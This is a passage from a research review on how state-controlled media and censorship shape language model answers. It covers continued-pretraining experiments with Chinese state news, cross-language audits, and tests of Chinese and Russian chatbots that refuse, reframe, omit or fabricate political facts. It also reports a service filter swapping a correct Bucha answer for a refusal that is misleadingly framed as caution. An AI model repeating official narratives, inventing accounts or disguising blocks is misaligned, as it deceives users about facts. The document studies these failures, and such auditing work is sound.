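Waight and colleagues tested how state text affects a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta that was originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained three copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents each. The first copy received news scripted by the government. The second received unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third received general web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

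The researchers then gave all the copies the same brief training in following instructions, mostly in English. They asked each copy 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 model that had not been trained on the extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, each copy's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

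After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two corpora also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. The effect weakened when they translated the instruction examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the language of the question can partly offset what a model learns from the news.

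A win rate measures how often answers become more favourable, but not by how much. A small change in tone on nearly every question would score higher than a reversal on half of them. The published examples include some large changes. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

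Another example shows why an answer's favourability is a poor measure of its accuracy. The copy trained on general web text described local elections as fair and China as having a multi-party electoral system. This is misleading, because the minor parties that China permits do not compete with the Communist Party for power. The copy trained on unscripted state news also described the elections as fair, but its answer was more informative because it mentioned that candidates need government approval.

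The scripted articles were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but training on them also made answers more favourable in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. Of these three, Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with Simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also shifted, though less than Chinese ones. Answers about other countries changed much less. A government's influence on text in one language can therefore affect the answers people get when they ask about that government in another.

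### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed state text in the same way, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, then chose which answer was more positive about its subject.

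They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries. The researchers had registered the experiment's design in advance.

They then used language models as judges so they could test more questions and models. For questions about China, the judges favoured the answer to the Chinese prompt in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. Correcting the judges' ratings with a sample of human labels made little difference. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the share ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 percent. These results fit the idea that models learn from media that also defend friendly governments, but they could also reflect what ordinary Chinese writers think of those countries.

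The researchers' own questions were blunt, such as whether a given leader is a dictator. To check whether real users would see the same pattern, they took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. The model's slant can then end up in text that other people read, with no sign of where it came from.

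The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. On the project website, the researchers repeated the language comparison with current models, and the newer ones tended to be even more favourable to China in Chinese.

### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues ran the same test on 37 other countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so that one government's media policy would affect much of the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

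Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues note that competing news outlets can increase demand for negative news, so part of the trend may come from criticism in free countries as well as from propaganda in unfree ones.

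The trend mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken, so it isn't just that some languages produce more positive answers in general. The trend held under other measures of media freedom and when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. It also held with Chinese as the comparison language for every model except Claude Sonnet.

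The result is a correlation across 37 countries. Governments that control the press also tend to control schools and punish dissent, which affects what citizens write online. The correlation could therefore come partly or wholly from these other forms of state influence rather than from state media.

### How far the six studies support the conclusion

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any rival explanation. The results do support one another. State text is in public training data, commercial models can recite it, adding it to a smaller model's training data changes that model's answers, and larger models show the pattern we would expect from that effect.

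The weakest inference is from the Llama experiment to commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles at the end of its pretraining, and recent training text tends to influence a model more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with far more text. The researchers present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

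The control corpus, general Chinese web text, also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, so some of the gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models may come from ordinary Chinese writing. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is more informative, because both corpora were Chinese, state-controlled and similar in subject. It shows that scripting has an additional effect, but can't show how much of the gap between languages comes from scripts.

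But the control corpus still reflected state influence, because removing documents that resemble state media does not restore posts that censors deleted or that people never dared to write. The favourable shift could therefore come partly from censorship. The researchers also say that their collections capture only some direct state intervention and almost none of its indirect effects.

The experiment also added text, whereas a data filter removes it. The effects can look the same on a two-sided dispute. In the earlier example with 700 documents for account A and 300 for account B, removing 95 percent of the A documents reduced the share for A to about 10 percent. Adding 5,700 copies of account B instead would also reduce it to about 10 percent (700 out of 6,700).

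The two models would still have learned different information. After flooding, all 700 documents for account A are still in the corpus, with their names, dates and places. A model could learn those details even if it usually repeated account B, and a more specific question might elicit them. After deletion, only 35 documents remain, and many details would be gone. Evidence that propaganda changes a model's usual answer therefore does not show that it removes knowledge.

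None of the six studies measures truthfulness or calibration. Many questions ask for opinions, and the more favourable of two answers may be the more accurate one. The results show that state media can change which view a model expresses. Showing that it makes a model less truthful would require questions with documented answers, and testing calibration would also require a measure of the model's confidence.

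### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Comparing answers in Chinese and English mixes the effects of censorship with differences of language and translation. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, reduced this problem by asking every question in Chinese, in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Writers in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A prompt can have the same wording and grammar in both scripts.

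The researchers asked seven models from American companies to "tell me about" 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, with 491 random nouns as a control. They ran each prompt ten times on each model. Two ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, one in Simplified Chinese and one in Traditional, show the kind of difference they were looking for. The Simplified answer described language, religion, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning some tensions with Han people. The Traditional answer described surveillance, mass detention and international condemnation, and accused the Chinese government of genocide. The Simplified answer is an omission under the usual definition.

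To measure such differences at scale, Ahmed and colleagues built CensorshipDetector, a classifier trained to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese-language Wikipedia articles. It correctly classified more than 99.9 percent of new articles from the same two sites. It also correctly classified 91 percent of news articles, labelling 93 percent of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87 percent of Chinese-language *New York Times* articles as uncensored.

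The lower accuracy on news suggests that the classifier had partly learned the house style of the two encyclopedias. State newspapers and *The New York Times* also differ in many ways besides censorship, so the news test can't show that the classifier detects censorship. The researchers converted all answers to Simplified characters before classifying them, which removes the most obvious clue. But Taiwan and the mainland use different words for many ordinary things, and some of those differences would remain after the conversion.

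With Chinese prompts, the classifier labelled more answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models as censored in Simplified than in Traditional. For the two Claude models, it labelled almost no answers as censored in Simplified but a substantial share in Traditional. A sentiment classifier also scored how opinionated the answers were. Answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were significantly more neutral in Simplified.

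Some of these findings are weaker because the scripts also differed significantly on random nouns. This happened for Llama 3.2 on the classifier and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the sentiment measure. Excluding the affected findings, no model shows the expected difference on both measures. Refusals are even harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues counted any significant difference between the scripts as possible evidence of censorship bias, but the seven models together produced more refusals in Traditional (9,835) than in Simplified (7,850).

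The researchers conclude that every model they tested showed some evidence of censorship bias, but acknowledge that they can say little about its cause. They ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, and they note that Chinese speakers around the world use both simplified and traditional characters. The study is good evidence that script affects a model's answers on sensitive subjects, but weaker evidence that censorship explains the difference. It doesn't show which answers were more accurate.

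### What the environment does without a data rule

All of this evidence about Western models concerns companies that did not have to follow the Chinese standards on training data. Some of what looks like the effect of a data filter would therefore probably occur without one. It is harder to establish how much, partly because that depends on what censors have already deleted.

Suppose again that censors delete 80 percent of the A documents, and a filter then removes 75 percent of the remaining A documents. The censors alone would reduce the share for A from 70 percent to 32 percent. The filter then reduces it to 10 percent, a further loss of about 21 percentage points. Applied to uncensored text, the same filter would reduce the share from 70 to 37 percent, a loss of 33 points. In this example, the filter lowers the share by fewer points when the text has already been censored.

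Chinese censors have had little control over what people write in English about June 1989, so an English-language corpus still contains detailed independent accounts. The companion standard on training data requires developers to filter every language they use. If they comply, the filter could remove much more independent information from the English text than from the Chinese text, and a model would lose accounts that might have filled the gaps censorship left in the Chinese text.

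The media environment also supplies state-written text that a political filter would leave in place. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly restrict access and sue AI companies. A copyright rule with no political purpose could therefore raise the share of state news in a corpus by removing independent news. The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. These conditions could also help a model learn accurate official information, such as a vaccination schedule.

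China-built models differ from Western ones by more than the shared environment would predict. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts, and Pan and Xu found that refusals depended less on the language of the prompt than on whether the model came from China. Western models share part of the slant, which gives a rough minimum for the environment's effect. Data filters may account for some of the remaining gap, but so may post-training, so the gap does not give a minimum for the filters' effect.

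## Audits of models built in China

Researchers audit a chatbot by asking it questions and grading its replies, so they observe only the combined effect of its training and the service around it. They have consistently found that many Chinese models decline political questions that American models answer. How often the remaining answers are false is less clear, because the audits differ in their questions and grading methods.

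### Refusals and wrong answers

Several later audits build on one by Pan and Xu. In June 2023 they wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, in the form "Please tell me about" followed by a person, an event or a law. They took the subjects from events that censors had deleted from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

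They put the questions to nine models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. In each of 100 separate conversations, a model received every question once, in random order, though Ernie Bot had fewer conversations at some settings. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". These are the approximate rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
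|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 8% |
| Three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2 | United States | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

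A model that refuses most questions has few chances to be wrong, so the last column may understate the difference. If its figures are shares of all replies, including refusals, then about 34 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 21 percent of BaiChuan's and about 9 percent of ChatGLM's. ChatGLM's rate would be similar to those of the GPT models.

Pan and Xu found three patterns among these answers, which they call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. Refutation disputes the question, as in the reply about the activist Wei Jingsheng, which added that everyone should obey the law and safeguard national security. Avoidance is a severe form of omission, as in the answer that left out the Great Firewall and described efforts to create a "clean space" online. Fabrication gives a false account, such as the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo. Pan and Xu do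 not report how common each pattern was, so DeepSeek's 22 percent is not a rate of fabrication.

Milder omissions do not count, so an answer that mentioned Gao Yu's arrest but not the reason for it would pass. Answer length is weak evidence of such gaps. According to Pan and Xu's supplement, DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, averaged roughly 590 characters on the 30 least sensitive questions and 400 on the full set. That is a drop of almost a third, compared with about 7 percent for GPT-4. DeepSeek may have left out sensitive facts, or it may have had less information to give.

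The 100 repetitions could help show whether a model's false answers were scattered guesses or repeated a version it had learned, but Pan and Xu report averages, which do not distinguish between the two.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese models might refuse more because their developers used different training text, served a different market or had fewer resources. Pan and Xu tested these explanations by asking most of the models the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Differences between Chinese and English text therefore don't seem to explain the whole gap. *Controlling information in the age of AI* also reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with over 100 prompts, gave almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

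Pan and Xu's language comparison is flawed, however, because some questions are blunter in English. One question asks about the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another asks about "internet commentators" in Chinese but the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government, in English. If blunt wording makes refusals more likely, the English refusal rates are too high and the language effect is larger than measured.

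The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less-sensitive questions, which cover subjects that people can discuss publicly in China, such as Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Weak engineering or a generally cautious style should have affected the answers to these questions too, so neither is likely to be the main cause of the wider gap on more sensitive ones.

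The check does less to rule out gaps in the training text. Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of less-sensitive subjects by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on them. A Chinese developer can therefore also collect plenty of text on these 30 subjects. A model with gaps in its training text would do better on them than on the rest, even if nobody had trained it to refuse anything.

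A refusal seems to be stronger evidence of a deliberate restriction than a wrong answer, since missing text alone would not train a model to apologise. But Pan and Xu counted "I don't know" as a refusal, so some of these replies could be honest admissions of ignorance.

The version of ChatGLM in the audit came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This fits the idea that the rules increased censorship, but it is only one model. Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

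### Changing one detail of a request

Comparisons between groups of models depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese and four American models on 58 harmful political requests, each paired with a harmful non-political request of similar severity. The refusal gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when the researchers dropped two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

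Their main experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. It uses 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in Chinese cities, a foreign democracy or invented towns. Half are for help with organising other people, and half are for help with research or writing that the citizen does alone. The citizen either supports or opposes a government policy. A request about the minimum wage, for example, mentions Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the fictional Riverton and Oakvale in a third. Only the place names and the word for the government change between versions.

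The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English:

| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Research or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing the location in a request from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. One of them, Kimi, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

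The experiment shows that these models treat Chinese politics as a special case, which a high overall refusal rate could not show. General caution cannot explain this difference, because the same model did not refuse the same task elsewhere. Lack of skill cannot explain it either, since Kimi was evidently able to organise a petition. The result also does not depend on the choice of comparison models.

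Research on Chinese social media has found that censors care more about posts that could bring people together than about criticism. Liu and colleagues also tested this in the models and found a similar pattern. Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. Even among requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 percent for solo work to 53.7 percent for organising. For non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising added only 8 points.

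However, the models were less selective than the censors in that research. They refused 42 percent of the requests that involved criticising the government but not organising people. Yet when asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time.

The models deflected in 23 percent of replies to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English, pointing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help without openly refusing. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened this gap, but it was still smaller than in English. An auditor who counts only refusals would therefore think the models more helpful in Chinese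 than they are.

The design does not show which stage of development produced the pattern. The American models also refused some requests about China but accepted the same requests about other places, so part of the effect can arise in companies that do not have to follow Chinese rules. The requests were for help rather than facts, so the results do not measure truthfulness.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

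Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese authorities have censored.

Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. These failures were most common for topics on legal institutions, politics and history. They did not occur for any of the 20 control topics, which were unrelated to China.

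The 72 cases show that R1 often changed the subject, but they are weak evidence that it withheld facts. The test checks for the user's own words, and a model asked about a protest in a certain town will probably repeat the town's name in its reasoning whether or not it knows what happened there. The test also misses fabrication, because an answer could repeat every word of the topic and still give a false account.

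A second test had a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. For 52 of the 286 topics about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" and R1 did not. But some of the words most often missing from R1's answers were "comment", "dimension" and "objective". A model might well use these words while planning an answer, for instance in a note to comment objectively, so V3 may have copied them from R1's reasoning.

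A model's answers can depend as much on the service that hosts it as on the model itself. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1 and a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service answered 100 China-sensitive questions. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the copy's did not. If both ran the same weights, the difference came from a filter, hidden instructions or some other feature of the service. However, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that found much more censorship in smaller models derived from R1 than they found in R1 itself, so at least some censorship appears to persist outside DeepSeek's own service.

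### Whether newer models refuse less and reframe more

A model can promote the official version of an event without refusing to answer or changing the subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested for this in models that answer questions about images. They showed seven Chinese and two Western models 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. In a separate test, they asked about some of the subjects by name, without an image. They counted an answer as reframing if it advanced the government's narrative against the documented record. One such answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride".

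The clearest change appeared in four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Release | Refused | Reframed | Median length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Four models are too few to establish a trend. Even a perfect rise across all four gives a *p*-value of 0.083, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are this extreme. The models also grew slightly in size, and the last one has a different architecture. Longer answers may matter more than either of these changes. An answer counts as reframed even if it also contains accurate facts, so a model that writes four times as much has more chances to include a phrase from the official account.

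Reframing often changed the facts as well as the tone. Among reframed answers that failed to convey the facts correctly, 57 percent fabricated or relabelled something, compared with 13 percent of the other failures. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because replacing a sensitive subject with a harmless one counted as reframing. Some of these answers could also be honest mistakes by a model that did not recognise the picture. When the researchers named the subject instead of showing it, reframing rose from 9.8 to 36.5 percent, and refusals from 1.4 to 25.0 percent.

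Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports on a test that the German company Aleph Alpha published in September 2026. The company asked six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and internet censorship. It judged 17 to 41 percent of each model's answers to be balanced. The other answers repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. Two comparison models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small, scored 70 and 92 percent.

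DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions and gave balanced answers to at least 17 percent, so at most about one in six of its responses can have been evasive or propagandistic. Its low score therefore came mainly from refusals. This newer DeepSeek model was refusing heavily after Qwen had moved towards reframing.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it benefits when Chinese competitors look untrustworthy. However, it published its method and example answers. Interpretic AI has a similar interest. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), it measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and then released a version with the censorship removed. By 1 November 2026, nobody appeared to have independently replicated Interpretic AI's measurements.

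Some recent Chinese models answer frankly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and described the violations as extensively documented, according to *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the testing company Vals AI. The evidence thus supports a shift from refusal to reframing in one family of image models, but not across Chinese models in general.

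When a newer model refuses fewer political questions, it can look more open while its answers become less reliable. Users who get a false answer instead of a refusal may also not realize that they need to look elsewhere. Suppose an older model refuses 50 of 100 political questions, answers 35 truthfully and gets 15 wrong, while a newer one refuses 5, answers 50 truthfully and gets 45 wrong. The newer model gives more true answers, but the share of its answers that are true is 53 percent, down from 70 percent for the older model.

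The shift also makes a model less honest if the official account replaces facts that the model has learned, but not if it never learned them. Telling which is the case requires evidence of what the model knows internally. China's standard on generative AI limits refusals, which could have encouraged the shift. But Qwen's largest proportional jump in reframing came in September 2025, before the standard took effect, so the limit could have caused it only if Alibaba had prepared early.

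### Facts and political positions

Many audits cover disputes in which facts and political positions are hard to separate. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. Some of the questions, such as who the president is, have a factual answer, while others, such as which country Taiwan belongs to, concern the dispute itself.

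All six Chinese models did poorly. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 passed none of the questions in either language, while GPT-5.2 passed all of them. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese. Ko suggests that the developers may have tuned the models to spread official views abroad, but calls this speculative.

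The evidence for that explanation is weak. A difference of one question in ten could easily be due to chance, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. For DeepSeek Chat, Ko reports a *p*-value of 0.046, using an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. An exact version of the same test gives 0.125.

The pass mark also combines several kinds of failure. A model fails if it refuses, uses a phrase from a list of Chinese government terms, or does not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Some of Qwen3 Max's zeros were refusals in the form of server errors, and others were answers that called Taiwan a province of the People's Republic. Under a literal reading, a model would also fail for accurately reporting that Beijing calls Taiwan an "inalienable part" of China. A model could also state correctly who governs Taiwan, take no position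 on sovereignty, and still fail. The score therefore measures agreement with a political position as well as truthfulness.

In Ko's study, R1's reasoning, as well as its answer, included the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A researcher who treated the reasoning as uncensored could therefore mistake the official line for what the model represents as true.

Vals AI's broader measure has the same difficulty. It counts an answer as leaning towards China if the answer agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority. An accurate statement that matches an official position could therefore count as a lean. Ozerov presents this as a measure of political alignment, and the results are not error rates.

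Tests built on specific false claims come closer to measuring truthfulness. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models with ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time. That figure may include evasive answers as well as false ones. Also, every claim was false and favoured Beijing, so a model that rejected everything the Chinese government said would have scored perfectly.

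### Answers graded by other models

Auditors often collect more answers than people can read, so they use language models as graders. These models grade refusals well. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code each response, and the combined result agreed closely with human coding of 480 responses. Subtler failures are harder for both people and models to grade. In Yang and colleagues' study, agreement among the three human experts was 0.97 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.39 on whether it advanced the official narrative, where 1 is perfect agreement.

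Yang and colleagues had two models grade all 21,708 answers. The main grader, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 10.9 percent of them as reframed. Human experts checked a sample of 200 answers. Most of the experts agreed with 86 percent of the grader's flags in that sample, but it flagged only 44 percent of the answers that most of them considered reframed. If these rates hold for the rest of the answers, the true share is about 10.9 × 0.86/0.44, or 21 percent.

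The comparison between countries also depends on the grader. By Claude's grading, Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as Western ones, but the ratio was only 1.6 according to GPT-5.5 and the human majority. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size.

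A model used to grade answers can have the same slant it is supposed to detect. Waight and colleagues found that several Western models describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English, so a Western model that grades Chinese answers may treat an official phrase as neutral. Keyword searches avoid that problem but miss most reframing. In Yang and colleagues' test, a keyword search found 73 percent of refusals but less than 5 percent of reframed answers.

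Pan and Xu's grading agreed with human judgement 83 percent of the time, so small differences in accuracy need care. Grading errors could plausibly explain the 2-point difference in complete inaccuracy between BaiChuan and GPT-3.5, which was not statistically significant, but they are less likely to explain DeepSeek's much higher rate.

The same result can have opposite meanings depending on the purpose of the test. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) used 2,303 questions to test how well models follow Chinese content rules. Chinese models scored higher, and the paper attributes high scores partly to refusals of ambiguous or borderline questions. Those refusals would count as censorship in Pan and Xu's audit.

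### Questions chosen to provoke censorship

Audits concentrate on subjects that censors are known to target. This makes restrictions easier to find, but it means that a refusal rate of 36 percent does not measure how often ordinary users are refused. The rate also depends on the mix of questions. A model that refused 5 percent of Pan and Xu's less-sensitive questions and 44 percent of the others would have an overall rate of 36 percent. If there were equal numbers of each, its rate would be about 25 percent. Rates from different audits are therefore not directly comparable, and a change from one year's audit to the next may reflect a new set of questions.

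The source of the questions can also favour one side. Human rights reports and archives of censored articles mainly cover cases where the Chinese government has something to hide. They are less likely to include cases where foreign accounts were wrong, such as the story that soldiers slaughtered students inside Tiananmen Square. A fairer test of truthfulness would mix true and false claims that favour the government with true and false claims that criticise it, so that a model that always took the same side would do badly.

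Auditors need to choose control questions as carefully as sensitive ones. Qiu and colleagues compared Chinese topics with subjects such as the Suez Canal blockage and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The two sets differ in political sensitivity, but also in how much Chinese and international text exists about them. A better control would be a Chinese event of similar size and age that censors had left alone.

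*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence operations. Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones. To check whether this was because they were better at recognising disinformation, the researchers added 50 factually grounded statements critical of China, including one about the military's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. Ten of the nineteen models treated these much like other political content. The researchers concluded that, for the two Chinese laboratories in the test, some of the apparent caution about disinformation was political censorship.

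## Comparisons across countries and languages

If China's data rules explain why Chinese models refuse or reframe questions, models from countries with other laws should behave differently, or at least fail on other subjects. To some extent they do. Russia's best-known chatbot repeats the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine or avoids the subject. But some American models decline to criticise the leaders of China and Thailand even though no American law forbids it, so a pattern of refusals doesn't by itself show that a government rule caused it.

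### Political figures in six languages

Noels and colleagues compared 14 models: seven American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. They gave each model a "tell me about" prompt for each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). This produced 156,486 answers.

Another language model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary of the same person. It classed 3.3 percent of the answers as refusals and 8.8 percent as hallucinations, meaning that they described someone else. The researchers dropped the hallucinations because a company is unlikely to make its model hallucinate on purpose. Dropping them is sensible in a study of deliberate restriction, but it excludes nearly 14,000 answers of the kind that missing training text could cause. The researchers would probably also have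 dropped the answer, collected by Pan and Xu, that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

To find omissions, a grading model checked each remaining answer against three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes banned by international conventions. For each item, the grader recorded whether the answer described the person as advancing it, harming it, both or neither. A model was counted as omitting a crime if its answer left out one that at least 80 percent of the models linked to the person.

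The 80 percent rule works poorly where the models' answers differ. The answers agreed on at least one crime, or on opposition to one, for only nine of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more than the others, but their answers were also shorter. Most of the models were Western, so the rule may also overstate omissions by non-Western models.

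Noels and colleagues conclude that companies mostly tailor censorship to their domestic audience. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, fit this conclusion best. Both refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, but their refusal rates were highest in Arabic. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, though it omitted a lot about them. Many of the other models showed no sign of this tailoring, so "mostly" is too strong for the group as a whole.

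With its default safety filters on, one American model, Gemini, did refuse most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law forbids chatbots from describing American politicians, so this was presumably Google's choice. A company can therefore be most cautious about its own country even when no law requires it.

### Russian models and the war in Ukraine

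Since 2022 Russia has made it a crime to spread what the state considers false information about its armed forces. The law applies to publishing rather than to training data, but it gives companies a reason to control their chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine.

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) audited six chatbots by asking each seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, including who provoked the war and whether Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. When asked in Russian, Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its answers and refused no questions. In English it refused 86 percent of them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86 to 95 percent correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, though some of their answers presented documented facts as a matter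 of perspective.

Each language had only seven questions, so 86 percent represents six answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent. The difference between Alice's Russian and English answers is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to give precise rates.

The audit also recorded a service filter overriding an answer. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that when Alice was asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it began with a correct answer, which the service then replaced with a refusal. The Lithuanian outlet Respublica reports that the replacement text says Alice may be mistaken on some topics and had better stay silent. If so, the refusal is misleading as well as unhelpful, because it presents a block as caution about making mistakes.

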